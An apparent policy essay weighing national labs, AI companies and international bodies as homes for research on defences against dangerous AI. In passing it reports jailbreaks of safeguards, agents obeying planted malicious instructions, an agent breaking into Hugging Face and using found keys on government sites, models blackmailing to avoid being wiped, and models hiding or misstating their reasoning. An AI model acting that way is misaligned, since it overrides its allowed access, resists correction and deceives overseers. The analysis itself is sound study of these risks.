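The British government set up its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in its science and technology department in 2023. Its job is to find out what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards work, and to advise ministers. It started with £100 million, and by 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Leading companies have voluntarily let it test their models before release, but it cannot compel companies to give it access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them.

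The institute's outputs include Inspect, free software for testing AI models, and an alignment research fund that opened with £15 million. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, its researchers reported finding a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. But the safeguards were improving. The researchers needed about ten minutes to find a method that would unlock help with biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Measurements like these help defenders decide which protections to copy.

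The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. It is much smaller, with up to $10 million allotted by Congress in 2024, roughly an eighth of the British institute's later budget. The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations. Under an agreement with the Department of Energy (2024), Commerce staff with the right clearances can also learn the results of classified evaluations. In 2025 the centre's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take remote control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

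Under a draft bill in the House of Representatives, the centre would also receive mandatory accident reports from developers with over $500 million in revenue and license the outside organisations that audit those developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The Energy Department's 17 laboratories are far larger, with about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan, a supercomputer for nuclear-weapons work, became the world's fastest in November 2024. A few teams already work on defences. Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research uses a tool called Lantern to study attacks on critical infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. In April 2026 Livermore opened a testbed for AI models that help run the electricity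 grid, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

The department's flagship AI programme, the Genesis Mission, is instead meant to double the productivity of American research within ten years. President Trump began it with an executive order in November 2025, and it connects supercomputers, AI systems, experimental facilities and scientific data. In March 2026 the department offered $293 million to teams working on 26 challenges, an average of about $11 million per challenge, ExecutiveGov reports. It has also signed agreements with companies including Nvidia, Google and Amazon Web Services. The laboratories therefore have people and machines that a countermeasure programme could use, but it would have to compete with other scientific research for them.

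The partnerships may also make foreign governments more wary of the laboratories' products. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* points out that the partnerships tie AI companies to institutions that remain central to the American nuclear deterrent.

### One defence from start to finish

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a program it had worked on with the NNSA to spot people who want an AI's help with nuclear weapons. This is probably the clearest example of a defence that needed a government's involvement.

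The work began in April 2024, when NNSA specialists started testing whether Claude, Anthropic's model, would give them dangerous nuclear information. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The list had to leave out enough detail that the NNSA could share it with Anthropic's engineers, who used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations as a spam filter sorts email.

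The NNSA tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts to avoid reading customers' conversations. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%. Anthropic then began running it on real conversations with Claude.

This was a promising first test, but it was too small to establish how often the classifier would flag innocent people. The figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves roughly 75 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 75 without an error:

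0.96⁷⁵ ≈ 0.05.

If people had a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics and 100 harmful ones in a month, the classifier would catch about 95 of the harmful ones. It would also wrongly flag 4% of the harmless ones, so reviewers would have to find the harmful ones among 40,000 false alarms.

In real use, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging some people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic used another system to summarise the flagged conversations together, which showed that they were harmless. The classifier also correctly flagged some of Anthropic's own testers, who were trying harmful prompts without knowing that it was running.

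The government supplied knowledge of which questions are dangerous, and the company supplied the model, the engineers and access to the conversations. The example therefore supports involving the state in the work, but not leaving it to a national laboratory alone. The classifier also protects only Claude. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers, but someone who downloads a model and runs it privately can leave the filter out. The cooperation was voluntary, and relations between Anthropic and the government have since worsened, most visibly in the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

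### When politicians change the mission

The main objection to national laboratories is that their work follows national politics. In 2025 the British and American governments gave their institutes new names and instructions within four months of each other. In February the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work would not change, but his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

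The British change probably did little harm to work on countermeasures, which are meant to stop cyberattacks, not bias. The American change went further. In its 2024 agreement with the Department of Energy, Commerce listed autonomy and loss of control among the threats to evaluate, alongside chemical, biological and cyber threats. Under Lutnick, Commerce told the renamed centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

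The centre's assigned priorities did not include loss of control. Staff could still study it, but a small office will mostly work on the priorities it has been given. Thirteen months later, OpenAI disclosed its agent's break-in at Hugging Face. The centre was also told to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which gives other governments a reason to distrust its warnings.

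Supporters of national work can reply that useful research continued under the new names, and the record largely supports them. The British jailbreak measurements, the repairs to ChatGPT Agent and the American centre's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek all came after the changes. In that evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The choice of a Chinese company suited the American government, but the finding is useful to anyone who runs the model. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, scientists elsewhere can repeat the test.

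The Energy Department's plans have also continued across administrations. Under President Biden, the department's *A New Frontier to Solidify Domestic Leadership* (2024) set out a programme to build powerful AI systems for science, energy and national security at all 17 laboratories. Under President Trump, the Genesis Mission has much the same aims.

Elected governments are also entitled to change what public money pays for. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. People who voted for that could reasonably expect the institute to change too. Voters can correct a laboratory's mistakes only if they can change its mission. This is a good argument within one country, but a rogue AI could also harm people in Lagos or Jakarta, who had no vote on what the American centre studies.

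Governments can partly protect this research from sudden changes without giving up national control. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They would be somewhat more independent of ministers. The House draft would write the American centre into law, which would make it harder for one commerce secretary to remake it. If the law also listed the risks the centre must study, Congress would have to vote before the centre could drop loss of control over AI from its research.

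## The case for leaving the work with for-profit developers

If most countermeasures are like the nuclear classifier, which Anthropic built and ran with the NNSA's advice, it makes sense for companies to lead the research and governments to advise them.

### What the developers already have

Developers can study the most dangerous models before anyone else. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says staff had seen preliminary evidence of this by mid-August. They could therefore start planning for an attacker with these abilities before most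 outsiders knew that one was possible.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. A laboratory that tests its defences only against released models learns little about how well they would work against models this powerful.

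Developers are also well placed to notice attacks early, because anyone who misuses a model through a company's service leaves a record on the company's servers. They don't always notice first, though. Transluce, an outside organisation that evaluates AI, reported an unsuccessful attempt to hack a US Department of Education website by agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

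A company that has a defence can add it to its products without negotiating with anybody, as OpenAI did when it quickly repaired ChatGPT Agent. In November 2026, OpenAI launched two defensive products within a week, both listed on its *Safety* news page. GPT-6 Cyber does cybersecurity work, and Control Room tracks and stops AI workloads, which is much of what is needed to shut down a system running without authorisation.

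Companies can also be sued when their products fail, so a developer has a financial reason to find a dangerous fault before a customer does. Governments are often immune from such lawsuits, and treaties usually give international organisations immunity too.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the need for defensive systems is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In an essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he expects powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, protect against rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures. Bengio also expects defenders to need powerful AI, but he concludes that companies should not be the ones to build it. Pachocki also warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*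 quotes his view that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full pace for much longer.

### Commercial models and the PHP flaws

Some defences already rely on commercial AI. In October 2026 security researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. They found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, ranks the discovery among the most consequential that AI has made in security.

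EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* reports that a firm called Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of two critical flaws in PHP. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* adds that researchers working with AI took two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug, which had stumped human developers, into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in). Attackers with the same model might have been as quick. OpenAI says frontier AI found the problem before attackers did, although an attacker who had found it earlier would have kept quiet.

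The repair went less smoothly, as the title of Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled across the finish line* (2026) suggests. The PHP project issued patches for four versions on 21 October. But word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the patches came out, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but no mass exploitation.

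This is good evidence for using the companies' models, but weaker evidence for putting the companies in charge. Calif, not OpenAI, found one of the flaws, the PHP project issued the patches, and website owners had to install them. A national laboratory or a member of Bengio's network could have done Calif's work if OpenAI had been willing to sell it access.

### "Teaching Claude Why"

Research that changes how a model learns takes more than rented access. It helps to own the model and the data behind it, as Anthropic did for *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The study is safety research, because it concerns the behaviour of the company's own models, but it also matters for countermeasures, since anyone who builds a defensive AI has to stop it from turning on the people it protects.

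In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the AI and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know what kind of training would prevent such behaviour, and whether the improvement would carry over to situations unlike the test.

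The researchers mostly used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both were trained on text from before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have recognised it. In the main comparison, the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on different sets of extra examples and measured how often it misbehaved when tempted to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes.

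| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers had expected the first kind of training to work better than it did, because every example showed an AI refusing a temptation very similar to those in the test. Adding reasons helped far more. In the most efficient set, the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user rather than facing a dilemma itself. Its answers followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This set matched the result of the large set with about a twenty-eighth of the material. When the researchers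 left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

Training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

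Kutasov and colleagues also show how a company could mislead itself or its customers about a model's safety. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, similar to those in the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A customer who looked only at the blackmail scores would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

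Anthropic has used the better techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5, so the research reached customers directly. Other developers can also copy the published methods, though Kutasov and colleagues warn that different models may respond differently. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat for rewards, and their audits cannot rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action in some untested situation. The same company trained the models, designed the tests and reported the results, so independent replication would be valuable.

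### Where profit and protection part

Bengio objects to for-profit laboratories because their investors expect growth. This objection applies even if everyone at the company is honest and careful, because managers who disappoint investors may lose their jobs.

A safer product may sell less. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are intended to limit what it does. An agent that stops more often to ask permission is safer but more annoying to use.

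A company has even less commercial reason to study harm from someone else's model, unless it can sell the resulting defence. Studying how its own model might escape poses a different problem, because the findings could frighten customers and investors.

Bengio fears that a company might hide a defensive discovery from its rivals. In a hypothetical market, four developers serve 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all users. If the largest found a way to stop agents from obeying hidden malicious instructions and kept it secret, 60% of users would stay exposed. A secret method for refusing bioweapons requests would protect even fewer people, because a terrorist could switch to a model without it.

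Liability reduces these problems, but only up to the value of the company. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

0.01 × $20 trillion = $200 billion,

but the shareholders' expected loss is at most

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

A $50 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth the money for the world but not for the shareholders. The kind of compulsory insurance Bengio wants would help if any insurer could cover such a large loss. Liability also gives a developer little reason to prepare for a disaster that a rival's model causes.

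Commercial interests conflict with sharing research less for some defences than for others. A company that helps to repair PHP protects its rivals' customers as well as its own, but it gains publicity for its model and reveals no secrets about how it trains AI. Publishing a training method is riskier for the company, because competitors can use it to improve their products. Anthropic still published *Teaching Claude Why*, so companies may share some valuable research even when it could help competitors.

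### Pauses, promises and worried employees

OpenAI has twice halted development because of safety concerns, first in July 2026, after its agent broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in September the company paused the training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The agents had found developer keys and used them to collect Department of Education data, all of which was public.

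OpenAI then changed its practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out layers of protection that include isolated test environments, alignment tests and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company learned from the Hugging Face incident that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and it now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

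In a later post, OpenAI and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that this had put it at a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their argument that a developer which holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. They want all developers to prove that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. They do not specify the exact limit.

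The pauses count in the companies' favour, because OpenAI gave up time that its competitors could use. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and outsiders could not overrule it. Anthropic argued in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Each may have been right about its own models, but the public had to rely on the company's word. OpenAI has since admitted four outside groups as assessors, under a protocol it published (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

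Agreements between companies could make it easier for each of them to hold back. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). A company that quietly dropped an expensive measure would risk little more than embarrassment. The accord does give journalists and employees a public promise to hold the signatories to, but other developers, including all the Chinese ones, did not sign it.

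The scientists whose October letter called for an international regulator thought voluntary commitments were not enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign it and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. If he's right, the companies' own engineers are probably the best people to fix them, though they may still need a regulator to make the repairs a priority.

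Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Sources said some models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

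Mills does not name the sources, and people who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. But neither company disputed the main concern in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security work.

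The report partly supports the case for company-led research, because the people closest to the models recognised the danger early. But it also weakens the case for leaving that knowledge with the companies alone. Some insiders favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies and offering outsiders their benefits through products. Outside defenders would then have to prepare for systems they couldn't test, and a few companies would hold the concentrated power that worries Bengio. Keeping the models in-house wouldn't remove the danger to the public either, since the break-in at Hugging Face involved unreleased models.

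### What a company's legal structure can block

Anthropic and OpenAI both have legal structures meant to protect their missions from investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's operating company became one in October 2025. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people the company affects.

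This makes it harder for a shareholder to win a lawsuit merely because the directors gave up some profit for safety, but it doesn't force directors to give up any. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a hospital or foreign government that the company had failed to protect could not sue.

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 made such a suit easier to bring. In an unlisted public benefit corporation, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed one, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%, as it is at Anthropic. Small funds could now sue the directors for neglecting safety, but also for neglecting profit.

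Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust can choose and remove some of the directors, eventually a majority. Investors who wanted a reckless chief executive would then need the support of directors they hadn't chosen. The trustees can replace directors who neglect countermeasure research, but they don't manage the company, so they can't order the research themselves or veto a particular release.

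Under the 2023 design, a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Selling shares to the public does not by itself abolish the trust, and how easily new investors could join such a vote depends on their shares' voting rights. These investors can also put pressure on the directors without a vote. If the share price falls after every safety delay, employees who own shares lose money, and it becomes more expensive for the company to raise capital.

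OpenAI's arrangement gives a non-profit more direct control. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them, although it owned only about a quarter of the company after the 2025 restructuring. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the operating company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, this requirement is stronger than the general duty to balance interests.

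The foundation's independence is less certain. When the restructuring took effect, most of its directors also sat on the operating company's board, so they would often have been overruling their own decisions. The power to stop a release also wouldn't prevent a model from causing harm during internal testing, and it doesn't require OpenAI to share a defence with its competitors.

The OpenAI Foundation could pay for defences that no customer would buy, including work at outside laboratories. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", the second of which overlaps heavily with such defences. But most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so its budget for this work depends on OpenAI's commercial success.

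## Two other international proposals: one central laboratory, or inspection first

Bengio's network is one international alternative to relying on companies or a single government, but some people would rather gather the researchers in one joint laboratory. Others want governments to first agree on limits for AI and send inspectors to check compliance, because they think more research will achieve little while companies can ignore the results.

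### A safety project that borrows its models

In July 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Bengio and ten co-authors, mostly from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published an early plan for a joint laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes four possible international institutions. One of them, the AI Safety Project, would resemble CERN or ITER, the multinational fusion experiment in France, with its own engineers and a lot of computing power.

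The project would borrow frontier models under agreements with the leading developers rather than build its own. Its staff would study what makes models dangerous, how to train them to be more reliable, and how to release them safely, including how to monitor them and respond to accidents. Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil-society groups to start the project, though governments would not necessarily run it. They want wider membership later so that developers around the world accept its findings.

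Most of this is safety research. Another of the four institutions, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would do the work closest to countermeasures. It would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or builds advanced AI and shares it with countries that lack it. Experts could use its models to study threats before they spread, repair software in critical infrastructure and counter disinformation campaigns. Ho and colleagues think this would be especially useful if training became so cheap that many people could build dangerous models.

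They also warn that sharing such an AI widely could arm the people it was meant to stop, because an AI that can protect people against other AIs would probably be a very capable general-purpose model. They suggest excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or requiring every member to accept common rules first.

Ho and colleagues doubt that the Safety Project would be the best way to do safety research. Companies may refuse to lend their models, and researchers who leave a company to join the project may understand its systems less well and leave the company with nobody to make those systems safe. Joint appointments would help with the second problem. But a project that only borrows models would struggle to build defensive AI that outperforms an attacker's, which is the most ambitious part of Bengio's plan. To build it, the project would have to merge with something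 like the Collaborative, an option that Ho and colleagues leave open.

### A monopoly on advanced AI

Three months later, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) made a much more drastic proposal, under which one consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do most valuable work better than people can. Member governments would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation, and would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger jobs. They would also track AI chips and restrict exports to countries outside the treaty.

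Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per training run. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI used about 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. The limit would therefore have ruled out a model already on sale. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

A fixed limit would also weaken as programmers found more efficient methods. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer could build GPT-4's equal without breaking the rule after

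log₂(10²⁵ / 10²⁴) ≈ 3.3 years.

Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the limit over time. Each reduction would extend the ban to more companies and universities, making the politics harder.

Inside the consortium, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them so that people could understand them and prove limits on their behaviour. They would move on to stronger models only if this succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The site would have no internet connection, and scientists who revealed secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as the host because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. A treaty would set up the consortium, ideally with the United States and China among its sponsors. Many countries would join the ban and share the benefits, but the most advanced research might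 be open to only a few carefully chosen scientists.

The consortium proposal focuses mainly on prevention. If the ban worked, the chief remaining danger would be the consortium's own models. If someone evaded the ban, the consortium would have the only legal AI strong enough to help with the response. But its staff would have spent their time designing safe systems rather than practising against hostile ones. If the consortium failed, no other laboratory could step in.

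Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, an idea they credit to Bengio. Their plan would then differ from Bengio's mainly in banning everyone else from developing advanced AI.

They did not try to show that governments would agree to such a ban, and agreement has become harder to imagine since 2023. Companies have trained models far above the proposed limit, and some have published the weights, which can no longer be withdrawn. Creating a monopoly would first require taking over or closing the most valuable work of several very large companies.

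### A "CERN for AI" in Europe

The European version is less radical and has much more political support. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has called for a European AI research council that pools resources as CERN does. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a costed plan in September 2024. Bálint Pataki, who co-wrote the plan, told The Next Web (2024) that it "might be the last chance for the EU to catch up" with foreign developers.

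Juijn and colleagues estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Their detailed calculation comes to €31.5 billion.

| Item | Three-year cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips at about €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A percentage of the chip price |
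| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |

Hardware and buildings take up 78% of the total. The aim was to match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026, but those companies were already raising their spending. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a venture that planned to invest $100 billion in American data centres but had not yet secured all the money.

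Juijn and colleagues don't want Europe to copy the American companies, which have more experience and better infrastructure. They would divide the laboratory's computing among three to ten programmes, each testing a different route to trustworthy AI. A later blueprint by the same think tank, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, suggests that the effort would be worthwhile even if only a tenth of the programmes met their goals. With ten independent programmes that each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

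1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

With three programmes, it falls to 27%. So a single laboratory can get some of the variety that Bengio wants from a network, provided its managers keep enough programmes going and don't all make the same mistake in choosing them.

The laboratory would aim to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up its useful applications. Research would cover four areas: how AI works and how to make it reliable, scaling up promising methods, applications to social problems, and hardware. At least a quarter of the spending on computing and staff would go to the first area. The proposed uses include defence, particularly cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, but defence would have no budget of its own.

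The laboratory might eventually build frontier models. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to be able to advance the most powerful systems "one day", if not at the start. Juijn and colleagues say it could train large models like those already on the market, partly to earn money and gain experience.

Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives. One panel of independent experts would check that the work followed the mission, and another would advise on scaling up and releasing systems. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The legal form would be a Joint Undertaking, which EU law already provides for, so the founders would not need a new treaty.

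The laboratory's main weakness for research on countermeasures is that it mixes aims. Petropoulos and colleagues require it to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one", with private co-funding and income from licences. A director with a promising product and an unfinished study of runaway AI would feel pressure to put the product first, because finance ministers would be waiting for it. This kind of pressure led Bengio to reject for-profit laboratories.

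Juijn and colleagues have a good argument against spreading the machines across every member country. Chips must exchange data very quickly during a large training run, and long distances slow that exchange. They therefore recommend one to five sites. But they calculated that each of five sites, with 40,000 superchips, could train a model as large as those the leading companies were developing in 2024. By that estimate, the same budget could have equipped five separate laboratories instead of one. Frontier models have since grown, so dividing the money today would leave each laboratory further behind the leading companies.

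The EU has since chosen to spend heavily on infrastructure. Its InvestAI initiative aims to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres called gigafactories, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*. But these would be data centres rather than research laboratories. Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen University, argued for a single European centre in February 2026, in a viewpoint written with Morten Irgens and summarised in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*. He says current EU schemes fall short of a real CERN. He and Irgens want talent, equipment and long-term public money in one place, and fear that officials will attach the CERN name to something weaker.

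Support also comes from people who have worked in the companies. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed scientific collaboration as AI approaches AGI. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, outlines a single civilian project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, in which countries and companies would pool their work. He offers the plan as a starting point for discussion. Neither man's support shows that a company would hand over its best model. Frazier, who studied CERN's history and structure, concluded that copying CERN for AI was unlikely to work. He prefers a panel of experts that meets at intervals to assess the risks, as the UN's climate panel does, because it would need far fewer resources.

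### Who could seize a central laboratory

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, warns that an illegitimate government could seize any such project. Brundage co-wrote it, so the worry isn't limited to people who dislike the idea.

The danger is greatest for the multinational consortium. If soldiers took over its site after a coup in the host country, they would control the world's only advanced AI, because the treaty would have stopped all other countries from building their own. Members could cut off chip supplies and impose sanctions, but the models would already be running. Putting the site on neutral territory makes an attack by a great power less likely, but a small country's police would then be guarding something that larger countries badly want.

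The European laboratory would be less worth stealing from, because American and Chinese companies would still have comparable or better systems. Its machines could also be spread across up to five sites in different countries. The Safety Project would hold borrowed models, and its hosts could keep the most sensitive ones on the developers' own computers. In each case, concentrating less power in the laboratory leaves less to steal but also makes the laboratory less able to counter a strong attacker.

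### The argument for a treaty and inspectors

Some AI safety advocates reject a central laboratory for a different reason. They think it would take up attention that governments need for enforcement. Part of their argument, made on the forum LessWrong, is that each version of a "CERN for AI" has a drawback. A new public laboratory that built its own models is politically realistic, but it would probably stay two or three generations behind the companies while adding one more competitor. Merging all the leading companies during a pause in development would reduce the danger, but the companies would fight it. A centre that did only safety research could discover useful methods, but nobody would have to adopt them.

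They would therefore begin with a treaty that sets red lines, limits no developer or government may cross. A red line might forbid releasing a model that can carry out a major cyberattack unaided. An inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would follow, because countries won't trust each other's promises unless someone can check them. Campaigners have asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but agreement by then now looks very unlikely.

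The argument depends on two premises. The first is that safety is held back mainly by a lack of enforcement and political will, not a lack of research. The second is that a catastrophe could be only months or a few years away, so governments should stop the most dangerous work before they invest in slower projects.

The head of the French think tank CeSIA defends the first premise in a 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The essay gives the example of DNA screening, which is still not compulsory, although experts have recommended it for years and it appeared in the US government's AI Action Plan. The essay also cites ratings of how companies handle risk, produced by the organisation SaferAI. The best company scored 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice already in use at any of its rivals would score 59%.

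These figures support both sides. Enforcing practices that at least one company already follows could raise the best score by 24 percentage points, a large gain that requires no new discovery. But that score would still be 41 points below the maximum. Some of that gap may be due to known methods that no company has adopted, while the rest may require research.

The essay also reports estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as now and about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He has since estimated a smaller improvement. The figures are one person's judgement, and part of the benefit comes from giving safety researchers more time, so they are little evidence that research is unimportant. The essay doesn't call for research to stop. Its author admits to a personal stake,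 since CeSIA does the kind of advocacy the essay recommends funding.

Among countermeasures, the first premise fits DNA screening well. It partly fits software repair, because many owners are slow to install patches that already exist. It doesn't fit removing a hostile AI that has spread to thousands of home computers, because nobody yet has a reliable method for governments to enforce.

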